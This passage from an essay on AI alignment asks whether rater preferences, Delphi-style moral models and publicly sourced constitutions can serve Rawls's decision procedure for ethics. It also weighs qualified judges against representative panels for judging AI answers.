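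More agreement among raters isn't always better. Ben-Moshe quotes Adam Smith's remark that long custom had made people in ancient Greece tolerate the killing of infants. Raters from that society might have had a very high kappa when judging whether the practice was acceptable.

A better experiment would have raters judge moral comparisons privately, discuss them in small groups, and judge them privately again some weeks later. If private choices moved in the same direction across many groups, not just within each one, and the groups included people with different upbringings, that would be evidence for the convergence Rawls hoped for.

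### What to do with contested cases

Under Rawls's rule, a developer would discard comparisons on which good raters remain divided. There is also a technical reason to discard them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports that when pairs with opposite preferences were mixed, the models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting. This makes sense, because if half the raters reward honesty and half reward tact, neither quality predicts which answer wins, but an accidental difference in layout might. Clearer and better-checked data improved the models' scores on every benchmark tested.

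But benchmarks usually treat one answer to each question as the right one, so they are a poor test of what a model has lost by never seeing contested cases. The brother will still ask about the dress, and if his kind of question isn't in the data, the reward model will score the answers using other comparisons, perhaps ones about customer service, without anyone having decided that those are relevant.

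Keeping the range of opinion is a better policy for matters of taste. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* supports this approach by interpreting Hume's joint verdict as including blameless differences. A model could give a short answer to one person and a long one to another, and neither would have reason to complain.

When raters differ on a moral question, the result depends on how the developer uses the range of their answers. A model that reproduced the 49–48 split in the Malaysian survey would tell some young people that the privileges were fair and others that they weren't, more or less at random. It would be better to treat an even split as a sign that the model should explain both positions. One of Rawls's principles of justice supports looking for such an answer, since it requires trying to secure the benefits of both interests before sacrificing one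 to the other. For the wedding dress, that might mean helping the brother find something true and kind to say.

Preserving the range of raters' views doesn't always work, because a chatbot sometimes has to choose. If someone asks it to write a post that half the raters consider hateful, it must either write the post or refuse. Preserving the range also treats all the views in it alike, however prejudiced some of them are.

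The remaining option is to accept that good judges may differ permanently, and that more than one answer may then be correct. O'Neil was prepared to accept this for different societies, and Carson's view allows it for some moral questions but not others. A developer might hold its model to whatever competent judges from very different societies agree on, such as the prohibition of slavery, and let its answers vary elsewhere. This is probably the most plausible account of what permanent disagreement would mean, but a developer would need evidence that the disagreement was permanent. When raters have only five minutes for each comparison, they may disagree for simpler reasons.

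Relativism is also awkward when people on opposite sides use the same model. Suppose the brother and sister in the care home dispute each ask the same chatbot who was right, and it gives each of them the verdict of judges with an upbringing like their own. Both answers might be correct by the relativist's standard, but the siblings still have to decide together what happens to their mother.

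## Whether a trained model can stand in for Rawls's principles

Raters judge only the answers they read, so something has to extend their verdicts to new cases. Principles do this in Rawls's procedure, and a model does it in preference training. If a model can replace the principles, a developer with competent raters already has most of what Rawls wanted. The researchers who built Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations, came close to claiming this.

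### How Delphi works

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi on a public website in October 2021. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe building Delphi from a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model had already had extra training on common-sense questions, because judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing about electricity. The researchers then trained it for about three days on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million moral judgments that they assembled from five existing datasets.

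| Source | What raters judged | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Everyday situations, for which raters wrote rules of thumb | 1,449,000 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, to find the less ethical one | 28,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts that might be offensive | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 21,000 |

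The total overstates how many judgments people made. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb about situations from an advice column, a story collection and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers reworded these rules to make more examples. From "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" they also made "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". They turned statements into questions and varied the grammar, and they report adding 1.2 million examples in this way.

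Delphi's reported accuracy is 92.8%, which seems to be the average of two results: raters found 91.2% of its written verdicts on situations plausible and 94.3% of its answers to yes-or-no statements. When Delphi sorted situations into three classes (good, bad, or a matter of personal discretion), it matched the Norm Bank's labels 80.4% of the time. That rose to 93.5% when the researchers merged "good" with "discretion", where always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.1%. GPT-3 scored between 60.2% and 82.8% on the main measure, depending on how many examples it saw first. GPT-4 later scored 79.5%, but both models are now several generations old.

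Delphi was 86.9% accurate after training on only 0.1% of the examples, about 1,400. The remaining 1.4 million added about six percentage points. Much of Delphi's apparent moral sense therefore probably came from the text and common-sense questions the underlying model had already learned from, rather than from the raters' verdicts.

### The appeal to Rawls

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a version of the procedure in Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, which they say he never carried out because it was unrealistic with the technology of 1951. Cognitive scientists tried it in small laboratory studies some fifty years later, and online rating and machine learning now make it possible on a far larger scale.

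They had two reasons for preferring examples to rules. The first was that AI systems couldn't apply abstract rules when the rules conflicted. The case they give, which is very close to the wedding dress, is lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the rule against lying conflicts with the rule against hurting people. This reason is weaker now that developers train models on long written documents such as Anthropic's constitution. The second was that people haven't agreed on moral principles, so researchers who wrote rules into a system would be imposing their own.

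Rawls needed considered judgments, however, not millions of them, and the Norm Bank took its raters' judgments as they were. A rater judging someone who runs a blender at 5 a.m., for example, hasn't heard from the neighbours. Rawls also proposed seven principles in 1951 without a computer, so technology wasn't the main obstacle to finding them.

The more important difference is that Delphi extends the patterns in people's judgments to new situations without anyone stating them as principles. Jiang and colleagues write that a careful theorist could first state the patterns as principles and then extend the principles.

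### Bringing principles back

Visitors soon got strange verdicts from Delphi. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, its answer was "reasonable" for spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, "okay" for $15,000 and for $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. Visitors could also easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept conditions before asking anything.

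*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, measured some of these faults. The researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, and 6.1% of the statements about people's wealth or social class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. The researchers take this to mean that the model had learned how people think the world ought to be as well as how it is.

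They tried two remedies. For the first, raters corrected Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. After training on these corrections as well, the model rejected 0.7% of the statements about rights instead of 1.3%.

For the second, they added principles. Given a case such as genocide for the greater good, the new system collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole description, on paraphrases and on its parts, such as achieving a greater good. It adds verdicts from the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not kill". It then looks for contradictions and sets aside verdicts as needed to make the rest as consistent as possible. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult cases from the website and lowered it by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

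Jiang and colleagues connect this with Rawls's later view that moral theory should work "from both ends". In their system, a rule can override a learned verdict, and learned verdicts can outweigh a rule in a particular case, but nobody revises the rule in response. In reflective equilibrium, someone who found that "do not kill" gave the wrong answer about self-defence would amend the rule and then apply the amended version to every case. Gert's rules also weren't drawn from the raters' judgments, so they aren't an explication of those judgments.

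### Reporting opinions and issuing verdicts

Jiang and colleagues maintained in 2021 that Delphi only described people's moral views. Talat, Blix and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that any system that issues moral judgments is normative, meaning that it tells people what they ought to do. A pollster who reports that 80% of people disapprove of something hasn't condemned it, whereas Delphi's output is itself a judgment, such as "it's wrong".

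Talat and colleagues also object to reaching moral verdicts by averaging opinions. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has one weight that anyone can check. An average of moral opinions tends to reflect the majority's view or the status quo. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on opinions there could reproduce the prejudice as a moral verdict.

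The objection is strongest against the definitional reading, on which the raters' approval would make the prejudice right. It also counts against the evidential reading, since averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most raters share. It is weaker against Rawls, who didn't average opinions and allowed a principle to overturn judgments that most people shared.

Talat and colleagues add that moral views improve through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, and that a model gives people no one to argue with. The raters don't know what verdicts the model will base on their judgments, and they can't withdraw those judgments. Nobody in particular is responsible for a verdict such as "it's wrong", so a person harmed by it has nobody to challenge. Rawls's second test of a principle, that competent judges would accept it after open discussion, requires much the same debate.

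Jiang and colleagues could answer that Delphi should report how opinion divides. Talat and colleagues grant that a good model might produce the same spread of judgments as a poll of the people behind its data. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested something similar by giving Delphi statements on American social issues from a website that matches voters with parties. He measured how contested each issue was with

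$$4\,p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of the website's users who say yes. The result is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10. Delphi's uncertainty had no detectable relation to it. On most questions the model was confident, whether or not the public was divided.

Rystrøm also found that Delphi's answers were closest to those of Democrats, less close to those of the website's users as a whole, and furthest from those of Republicans. The website's users probably aren't typical Americans, and the Norm Bank's raters were a different group, so this doesn't show that Delphi's answers differed from its own raters' judgments. But Delphi is a poor substitute for a poll on contested questions.

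Jiang and colleagues make more modest claims about Delphi in the journal version. In 2021 they wrote that it "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time", whereas in 2025 they wrote that its predictions match raters' labels that often. They now describe it as predicting the judgments of American participants, most of them educated and white, and say they don't necessarily endorse those judgments. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide", but they still think a model may one day learn moral principles that nearly all societies share.

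### Prediction and explication

There is a reasonable case for letting a model replace an explication, because an explication only has to yield the judges' decisions, whatever caused them. If matching those decisions is all that counts, it shouldn't matter that a model does so by multiplying billions of numbers.

But Rawls also wanted a few principles in ordinary language, so that people could apply them. A person can consult Delphi but can't apply its 11 billion parameters to the care home herself. She also can't discuss the parameters with someone who disagrees, so they can't be tested by whether people accept them after open discussion. She could discuss Delphi's verdicts one by one, but then she would be judging the cases again.

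The two also differ in what their errors reveal. One considered judgment that contradicts an explication shows that the explication is unsatisfactory, and usually which principle is at fault. A wrong verdict from a trained model only adds to its error rate. After extra training, Delphi rejected about 57 statements about rights instead of about 105, but nobody could say what had changed in the model or which groups it would fail next. The principle that everybody has a right to own property covers all 213 kinds of people. Jiang and colleagues relied on principles of this sort to find Delphi's errors.

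An explication can also show that a judgment was mistaken. For example, the principle against blaming people for what they can't change can show that someone was wrongly blamed. A model can only show that a choice was unusual, which is useful for finding a rater who clicked the wrong button. But a model trained on the verdicts of slave-ship captains in 1750 would mark the verdict of the one captain who objected as an error, without giving him any reason to think he was wrong.

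A verdict without a reason can leave it unclear what kind of verdict it is. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi answered "it's bad" when asked about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. That is true as medical advice, but nobody thinks the drinker has done wrong. Delphi's training data used the same label for unhealthy, rude and immoral acts.

Models do better at extending judgments to new cases, which Rawls also asked of principles. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple ones. When the context changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and by the same amount about three-quarters of the time. No short list of principles has been shown to do as well on cases like these. But Rawls wanted help with the questions that divide people, and the ETHICS dataset omits mercy killing and capital punishment by design.

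### What a reward model responds to

A model can also match people's choices by relying on features that nobody would accept as reasons. Reward models are especially prone to this because they learn from whole answers, in which good qualities appear alongside accidental ones, such as formatting or a broken web address.

Length is the best-documented case. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied preference training in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement from preference training. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, so the finding doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, but we can't tell from the score whether they were.

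Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for honesty and half a point for every 100 extra words. Response B is honest about the dress, while response A recommends a lie but is 250 words longer. A gets 1.25 points for its extra length and B gets 1 point for honesty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's 0.25-point lead gives it a 56% chance of being picked. Anyone looking at the scores would conclude that people slightly prefer the lie. But no competent judge would have accepted the rule "prefer the longer answer, even if it recommends lying" if somebody had written it down.

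### Extracting principles from ratings

Researchers have tried to turn raters' choices into written principles of this kind. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) call their method *Inverse Constitutional AI* because it reverses Anthropic's approach, deriving a constitution from the choices. A language model proposes rules that would explain why a rater picked one answer over another. The researchers group similar rules, remove duplicates, check how often each rule predicts the rater's choice, and keep a handful of the best. They then give only that list to a language model and measure how many of the original choices it can reconstruct.

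This is very close to Rawls's definition of an explication, with a language model in the role of the competent person. However, the model may pick the same answers as the raters because of its own training rather than the list. Findeis and colleagues therefore included data in which they had reversed people's choices, so that the model's habits would mislead it, and the lists still helped. They also tried the method on choices from the public and from groups with different backgrounds, where reconstruction was far from perfect.

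A list of principles couldn't perfectly reconstruct the choices of raters who disagree. If 73% of raters favour honesty about the dress, a list that always favours honesty reconstructs 73% of their choices on that pair, and no other list can do better. Leaving out contested judgments, as Rawls did, would avoid the problem.

How would such a list fare on his four tests?

To pass the first test, a principle has to belong to a successful explication of considered judgments. The method can find principles that fit the choices it is given, but if those choices were hurried, the principles will accurately summarize only hurried choices. If qualified raters gave slow, confident and repeated verdicts, a list of principles might pass, at least for a limited subject such as how to answer people who ask for comfort.

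An extracted list of rules could also be put to the second test, acceptance after free discussion, but a reward model can't. A developer could ask the raters whose choices produced the rules whether they accept them. Some would surely be embarrassed to learn that they had been rewarding longer answers. Asking is necessary because a rule can fit a rater's choices perfectly without her approving of it.

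The third test is whether a principle helps with new and disputed cases. Researchers can test a list of principles on new cases by checking it against choices they held back. For disputed cases, judges would have to find the answers acceptable after discussing them. A rule as general as "prefer the honest answer" doesn't settle how to weigh honesty against kindness.

The fourth test is the hardest because people must be willing to give up a judgment that conflicts with the principle. The method scores a rule by how well it fits the raters' choices, so if most raters blamed people for things they couldn't change, it would reject a rule against doing so. Someone would have to take that rule from another source, as Jiang and colleagues did with Gert's rules, and then persuade the judges to accept it.

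Even if a list passed all four tests, the model would still have to follow it. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a written constitution lets people inspect and debate the norms behind an AI system, but doesn't show the reasoning behind any single answer. A model trained on the rule "prefer the honest answer" may have learned to prefer long answers. The developer could check for this by asking competent people to apply the list to a few hundred new cases, including the care home, and comparing their decisions with the model's.

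## Qualified judges or a representative sample

A developer who checks a model against a panel's verdicts needs a reason to follow that panel. One possible reason is that its members are likely to be right. Another is that the panel represents the millions of people affected by a chatbot's answers. The second reason concerns legitimacy, which is the right to decide even if the decision turns out badly.

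A developer who wants correct verdicts should pick people who know the facts and weigh them fairly. If the panel is meant to represent the public, however, the developer shouldn't exclude people for poor judgment, because they belong to the public too. The developer should then choose people at random, which gives everyone the same chance of serving, or by quota, which gives each group seats in proportion to its numbers.

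A lottery can leave a small group out. If 1% of a population belongs to the group, a random panel of 100 has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of containing none of its members. Quotas prevent this only for the groups that somebody thought to list. Coyne also distinguishes a representative pool, which mirrors the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. One seat in 100 is a fair share for the small group, but a developer who wants to know what harms its members should ask more than one of them.

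### Who the raters are

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, so it selected them neither at random nor for moral competence. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the contractors anonymously, and 19 replied. About three-quarters of those were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Anthropic's early data came mostly from about 20 Americans. Developers rarely publish such figures for current models.

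It is harder still to say how far raters' moral views differ from the public's, because that would take a survey asking both groups the same questions. The available evidence is indirect. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that properly counting the outvoted raters cut a toxic-comment classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

In Gordon and colleagues' system, a developer specifies the makeup of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description and combines their predicted votes. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

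Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries that matched the dataset's own mix of raters. The second ratio is probably so large because the dataset contained very few non-binary raters. The new juries changed 14% of the system's verdicts.

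The moderators weren't trying to mirror the population. Gordon and colleagues suggest, for example, giving women and Black people a central place on the jury because they are common targets of online abuse. Being a common target is then a kind of qualification, and the person composing the jury decides who has it. Gordon and colleagues recommend the method for "a well-intentioned actor", but someone with worse intentions could use it to pack a jury.

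### When one group chooses for another

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested what happens when some people choose a model for everybody. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses on a slider without being told what a good response was.

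The researchers then drew groups of between 10 and 100 people from a census-matched sample, let each group pick the model it liked best, and measured how much other people liked that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model the population disliked. In the American sample, groups of men generally made worse choices for everyone than mixed groups of the same size.

When 100 White people chose the model, the population as a whole did slightly better than when a representative 100 chose, but non-White people did worse. This weakens the case for representative pools if it rests only on pleasing more people on average, since here the average hid a loss to a minority. No model would have suited most people, either. Americans picked even the most popular one only 45% of the time when it was an option.

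These results are about choosing among existing models, all now old, with responses of about 50 words. Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings for these tests, so the results don't show how much a wider pool of raters changes a model's behaviour. Their participants were also still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

### Asking the public for principles

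Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and asked them what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They selected from these by group-aware consensus. Software sorted the voters into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement $s$ received the score

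$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s),$$

the product of its approval rates in the groups. There turned out to be two groups. Suppose that two-thirds of voters belong to one group, and that 95% of them support a statement which only 40% of the other group supports. Overall support is 77%, but the score is $0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.38$. The cut-off was 0.723, so even a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would narrowly have missed it.

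*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little unfair, since a statement that one group mostly rejects can't pass, no matter how large the other group is. But the rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If blind people vote like everyone else on most statements, they won't form a group, and sighted people can outvote them on the one statement that matters to them.

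Huang and colleagues then trained two versions of a model that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one gave more weight to impartiality and to the needs of disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories tested and did about as well at language and mathematics.

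Yet its answers to opinion-poll questions matched those of every American political group less closely than the other model's, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had apparently asked for an impartial assistant, which doesn't reflect the public's politics. A developer who wants a model to represent people therefore has to decide whether it should reflect their opinions or behave as they want it to.

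Participants voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left the model to weigh principles that conflict. "Be honest" and "be kind" could both pass with high scores, and the votes still wouldn't settle how the model should answer the brother who asks about the wedding dress.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four responses to each of five to 20 prompts on which opinions differ, and explained the rankings. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time, and differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

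The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI notes that human preference data had already shaped the model doing the ranking, and this probably influenced how it read the rules. OpenAI's staff also chose the prompts and decided how to respond to the gaps, adopting some changes to the Model Spec, postponing others, and setting some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. They didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

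Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) followed up with the same participants in *CoVal* to find out what lay behind their rankings. Participants rated about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts from −10 to 10, and wrote some of the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues distilled these to at most four compatible criteria per prompt. When people compared new answers, they preferred the one that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also used the criteria to score OpenAI's models, and warn that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

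A forum in November 2025 gave people more help. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. They talked in small groups and questioned experts, and academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere took part.

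Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but in discussion they became open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. The lab's announcement includes no figures for how many people changed their minds and no report that any company changed a product as a result.

Coyne thinks a panel has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by it. None of these exercises was binding, so they gave developers useful evidence of what the public thinks. Coyne also warns of a kind of laundering in which a developer presents decisions as the public's while keeping control of them. OpenAI did at least disclose its internal review.

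### The prejudices of the public

A representative sample of a prejudiced population will be prejudiced. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that strong public support would not make a discriminatory policy just, and that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with the rating procedure and not necessarily with justice. Hume, Firth and Rawls put conditions on judges to keep such prejudice out.

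The public-input projects also filter opinions and participants, though less openly. Huang and colleagues deleted hateful statements before counting the votes. They also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because earlier trials without this screen had produced poor data. These precautions are sensible, but they involve judging which opinions deserve a hearing and who is competent to give one.

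Members of the public may also judge better than this objection implies. One of Hitzig and colleagues' prompts comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants gave a negative average rating to the criterion that the model should help him as long as its advice was legal. But they were rating a crude example, as individuals with no stake in the manager's firm.

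### Rule by whoever writes the test

One alternative is to let better judges decide. Estlund argues against the political version of this idea in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He is willing to grant that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know those answers better than others. But he denies that this entitles them to rule, because being right about what someone should do doesn't give you the right to make them do it.

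Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will reject any particular list of the wise. He also considers John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century proposal to give educated people extra votes. Education may well improve judgment, but educated people may also come disproportionately from certain classes and races, and share unidentified biases that do more harm than their education does good.

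A qualification test for raters could have this effect even if none of its questions were about opinions. Suppose 35% of adults have a degree, and 40% of them pass the test, compared with 20% of everyone else. Graduates who pass would make up 14% of all adults and other people who pass would make up 13%, so about 52% of those who pass would be graduates. Rawls's warning against defining competence by class applies whether a test does this by accident or on purpose. A developer could restore the balance with quotas among those who pass, but the test's writers would still have decided who was fit to judge.

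Estlund was writing about governments, which can force people to obey. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can switch to another, and Coyne thinks developers are entitled to settle matters of style themselves. The objection is more serious if a few models come to influence what many people can say, learn or obtain. Abiri assumes that AI will transform relations of power, though he admits this is unproven. He therefore proposes that the public draft a constitution, through hearings and citizens' assemblies, and that every frontier model in the country be trained with it.

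Nothing like this exists yet. Lawfare points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic presents Claude's constitution as a description of its own intentions.

### Choosing by lot, then informing

A citizens' assembly combines the two approaches. The organisers choose ordinary people by lot, usually with quotas, and then give them information, time and a chance to discuss. Because members gain the knowledge they need after the draw, the organisers don't have to exclude people who lack it, as a qualification test would.

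This also fits Estlund's view that fairness isn't enough. Tossing a coin to choose a law would treat everyone equally, but he wants a procedure that everyone can accept and that does better than chance. OpenAI's participants in 2025 worked alone, although according to Silicon Republic, the company once defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions.

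Such a panel meets some of the conditions that Hume, Firth and Rawls place on judges and fails others.

| Condition | How a panel chosen by lot and then informed does |
|---|---|
| Careful inquiry into the facts (Rawls) | Well, if the briefing is fair and members can question experts |
| A hearing for everyone concerned (Rawls) | Well, if the organisers invite the people affected |
| No personal stake (Firth, Rawls) | Mostly well, since members serve once and don't depend on the developer for work |
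| Freedom from prejudice (Hume) | Partly, since members may notice one another's prejudices but not those they all share |
| Equal care for every interest (Rawls) | Uncertain, because a lottery doesn't select for sympathy |
| Practice and comparison (Hume) | Badly, because most members are new to the task |
| Stable verdicts (Rawls) | Unknown until several panels judge the same cases |
| Judgment without systematic use of principles (Rawls) | Badly, if the panel agrees on rules before it judges |
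| Complete knowledge and a vivid grasp of every position (Firth) | Not at all |

The main advantage of a randomly drawn, briefed panel over hired raters is that its members are better informed and more independent. Whoever writes the briefing gains influence over the panel, so Stanford had outsiders check its briefing materials. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend on AI policy probably differ from those who decline, so organisers have to adjust the draw.

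### One prompt, three panels

One of Hitzig and colleagues' prompts comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The parent doesn't say what those beliefs are or how old the child is. Suppose response A offers wording that lets the parent explain the family's beliefs, whatever they are, without shaming anyone. Response B tells the parent that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as any others and offers a script that says so. Both include a promise that the parent will love the child regardless.

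A qualified panel would probably notice what is missing. Its members might ask for the child's age, and would consider that the child may be gay. They might look up what happens to gay teenagers whose parents reject them. They would then have good grounds to rule out any script that threatens or humiliates. Whether to prefer B is a harder question, and the result could depend on the entrance test. If the examiners treat a traditional religious view as a failure of sympathy, the panel will choose B almost unanimously, and the developer will learn only what its examiners believed. Examiners in a conservative country could produce the opposite verdict in the same way.

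For a representative pool, the outcome depends on where the developer draws it. Say that 90% of people with liberal views pick B and 10% of people with traditional views do. In a country where 60% are liberal, B gets

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

of the choices. Where 40% are liberal, it gets 42%. Preference training would push the model toward B in one country and toward A in the other. Huang and colleagues' rule would drop B's claim in both, since its score is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. It would keep the promise of love if, say, 95% of one group and 90% of the other supported it, because the score would be about 0.86.

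The actual participants in Hitzig and colleagues' study wanted the model to encourage unconditional love, provide a short script, keep a neutral tone without personal opinions, and affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The last two are hard to combine, although the short lists are supposed to contain only compatible criteria. In the published scores, one of OpenAI's models meets both, but its answer never states that the relationships are equally legitimate. On average, only about 17 people rated the criteria for each prompt, and about a third of all participants lived in the United States.

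An informed panel chosen by lot could hear from a child psychologist, religious parents, and gay adults who grew up in religious homes, then vote privately. It might well settle on a conditional answer, much as the Stanford participants accepted riskier agents with safeguards and preferred agents that ask about people's norms to agents that assume them. For example, the model could ask about the child's age and the parent's beliefs, help with wording, always include the reassurance, and refuse to write anything that shames the child. Members might still split over whether to affirm same-sex relationships, and the developer would have to decide whether to follow the majority.

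The child has the most at stake but couldn't vote on a panel of adults, though the panel could listen to people who were once in the child's position. Kirk's and Huang's participants were also all adults, and age quotas start at 18.
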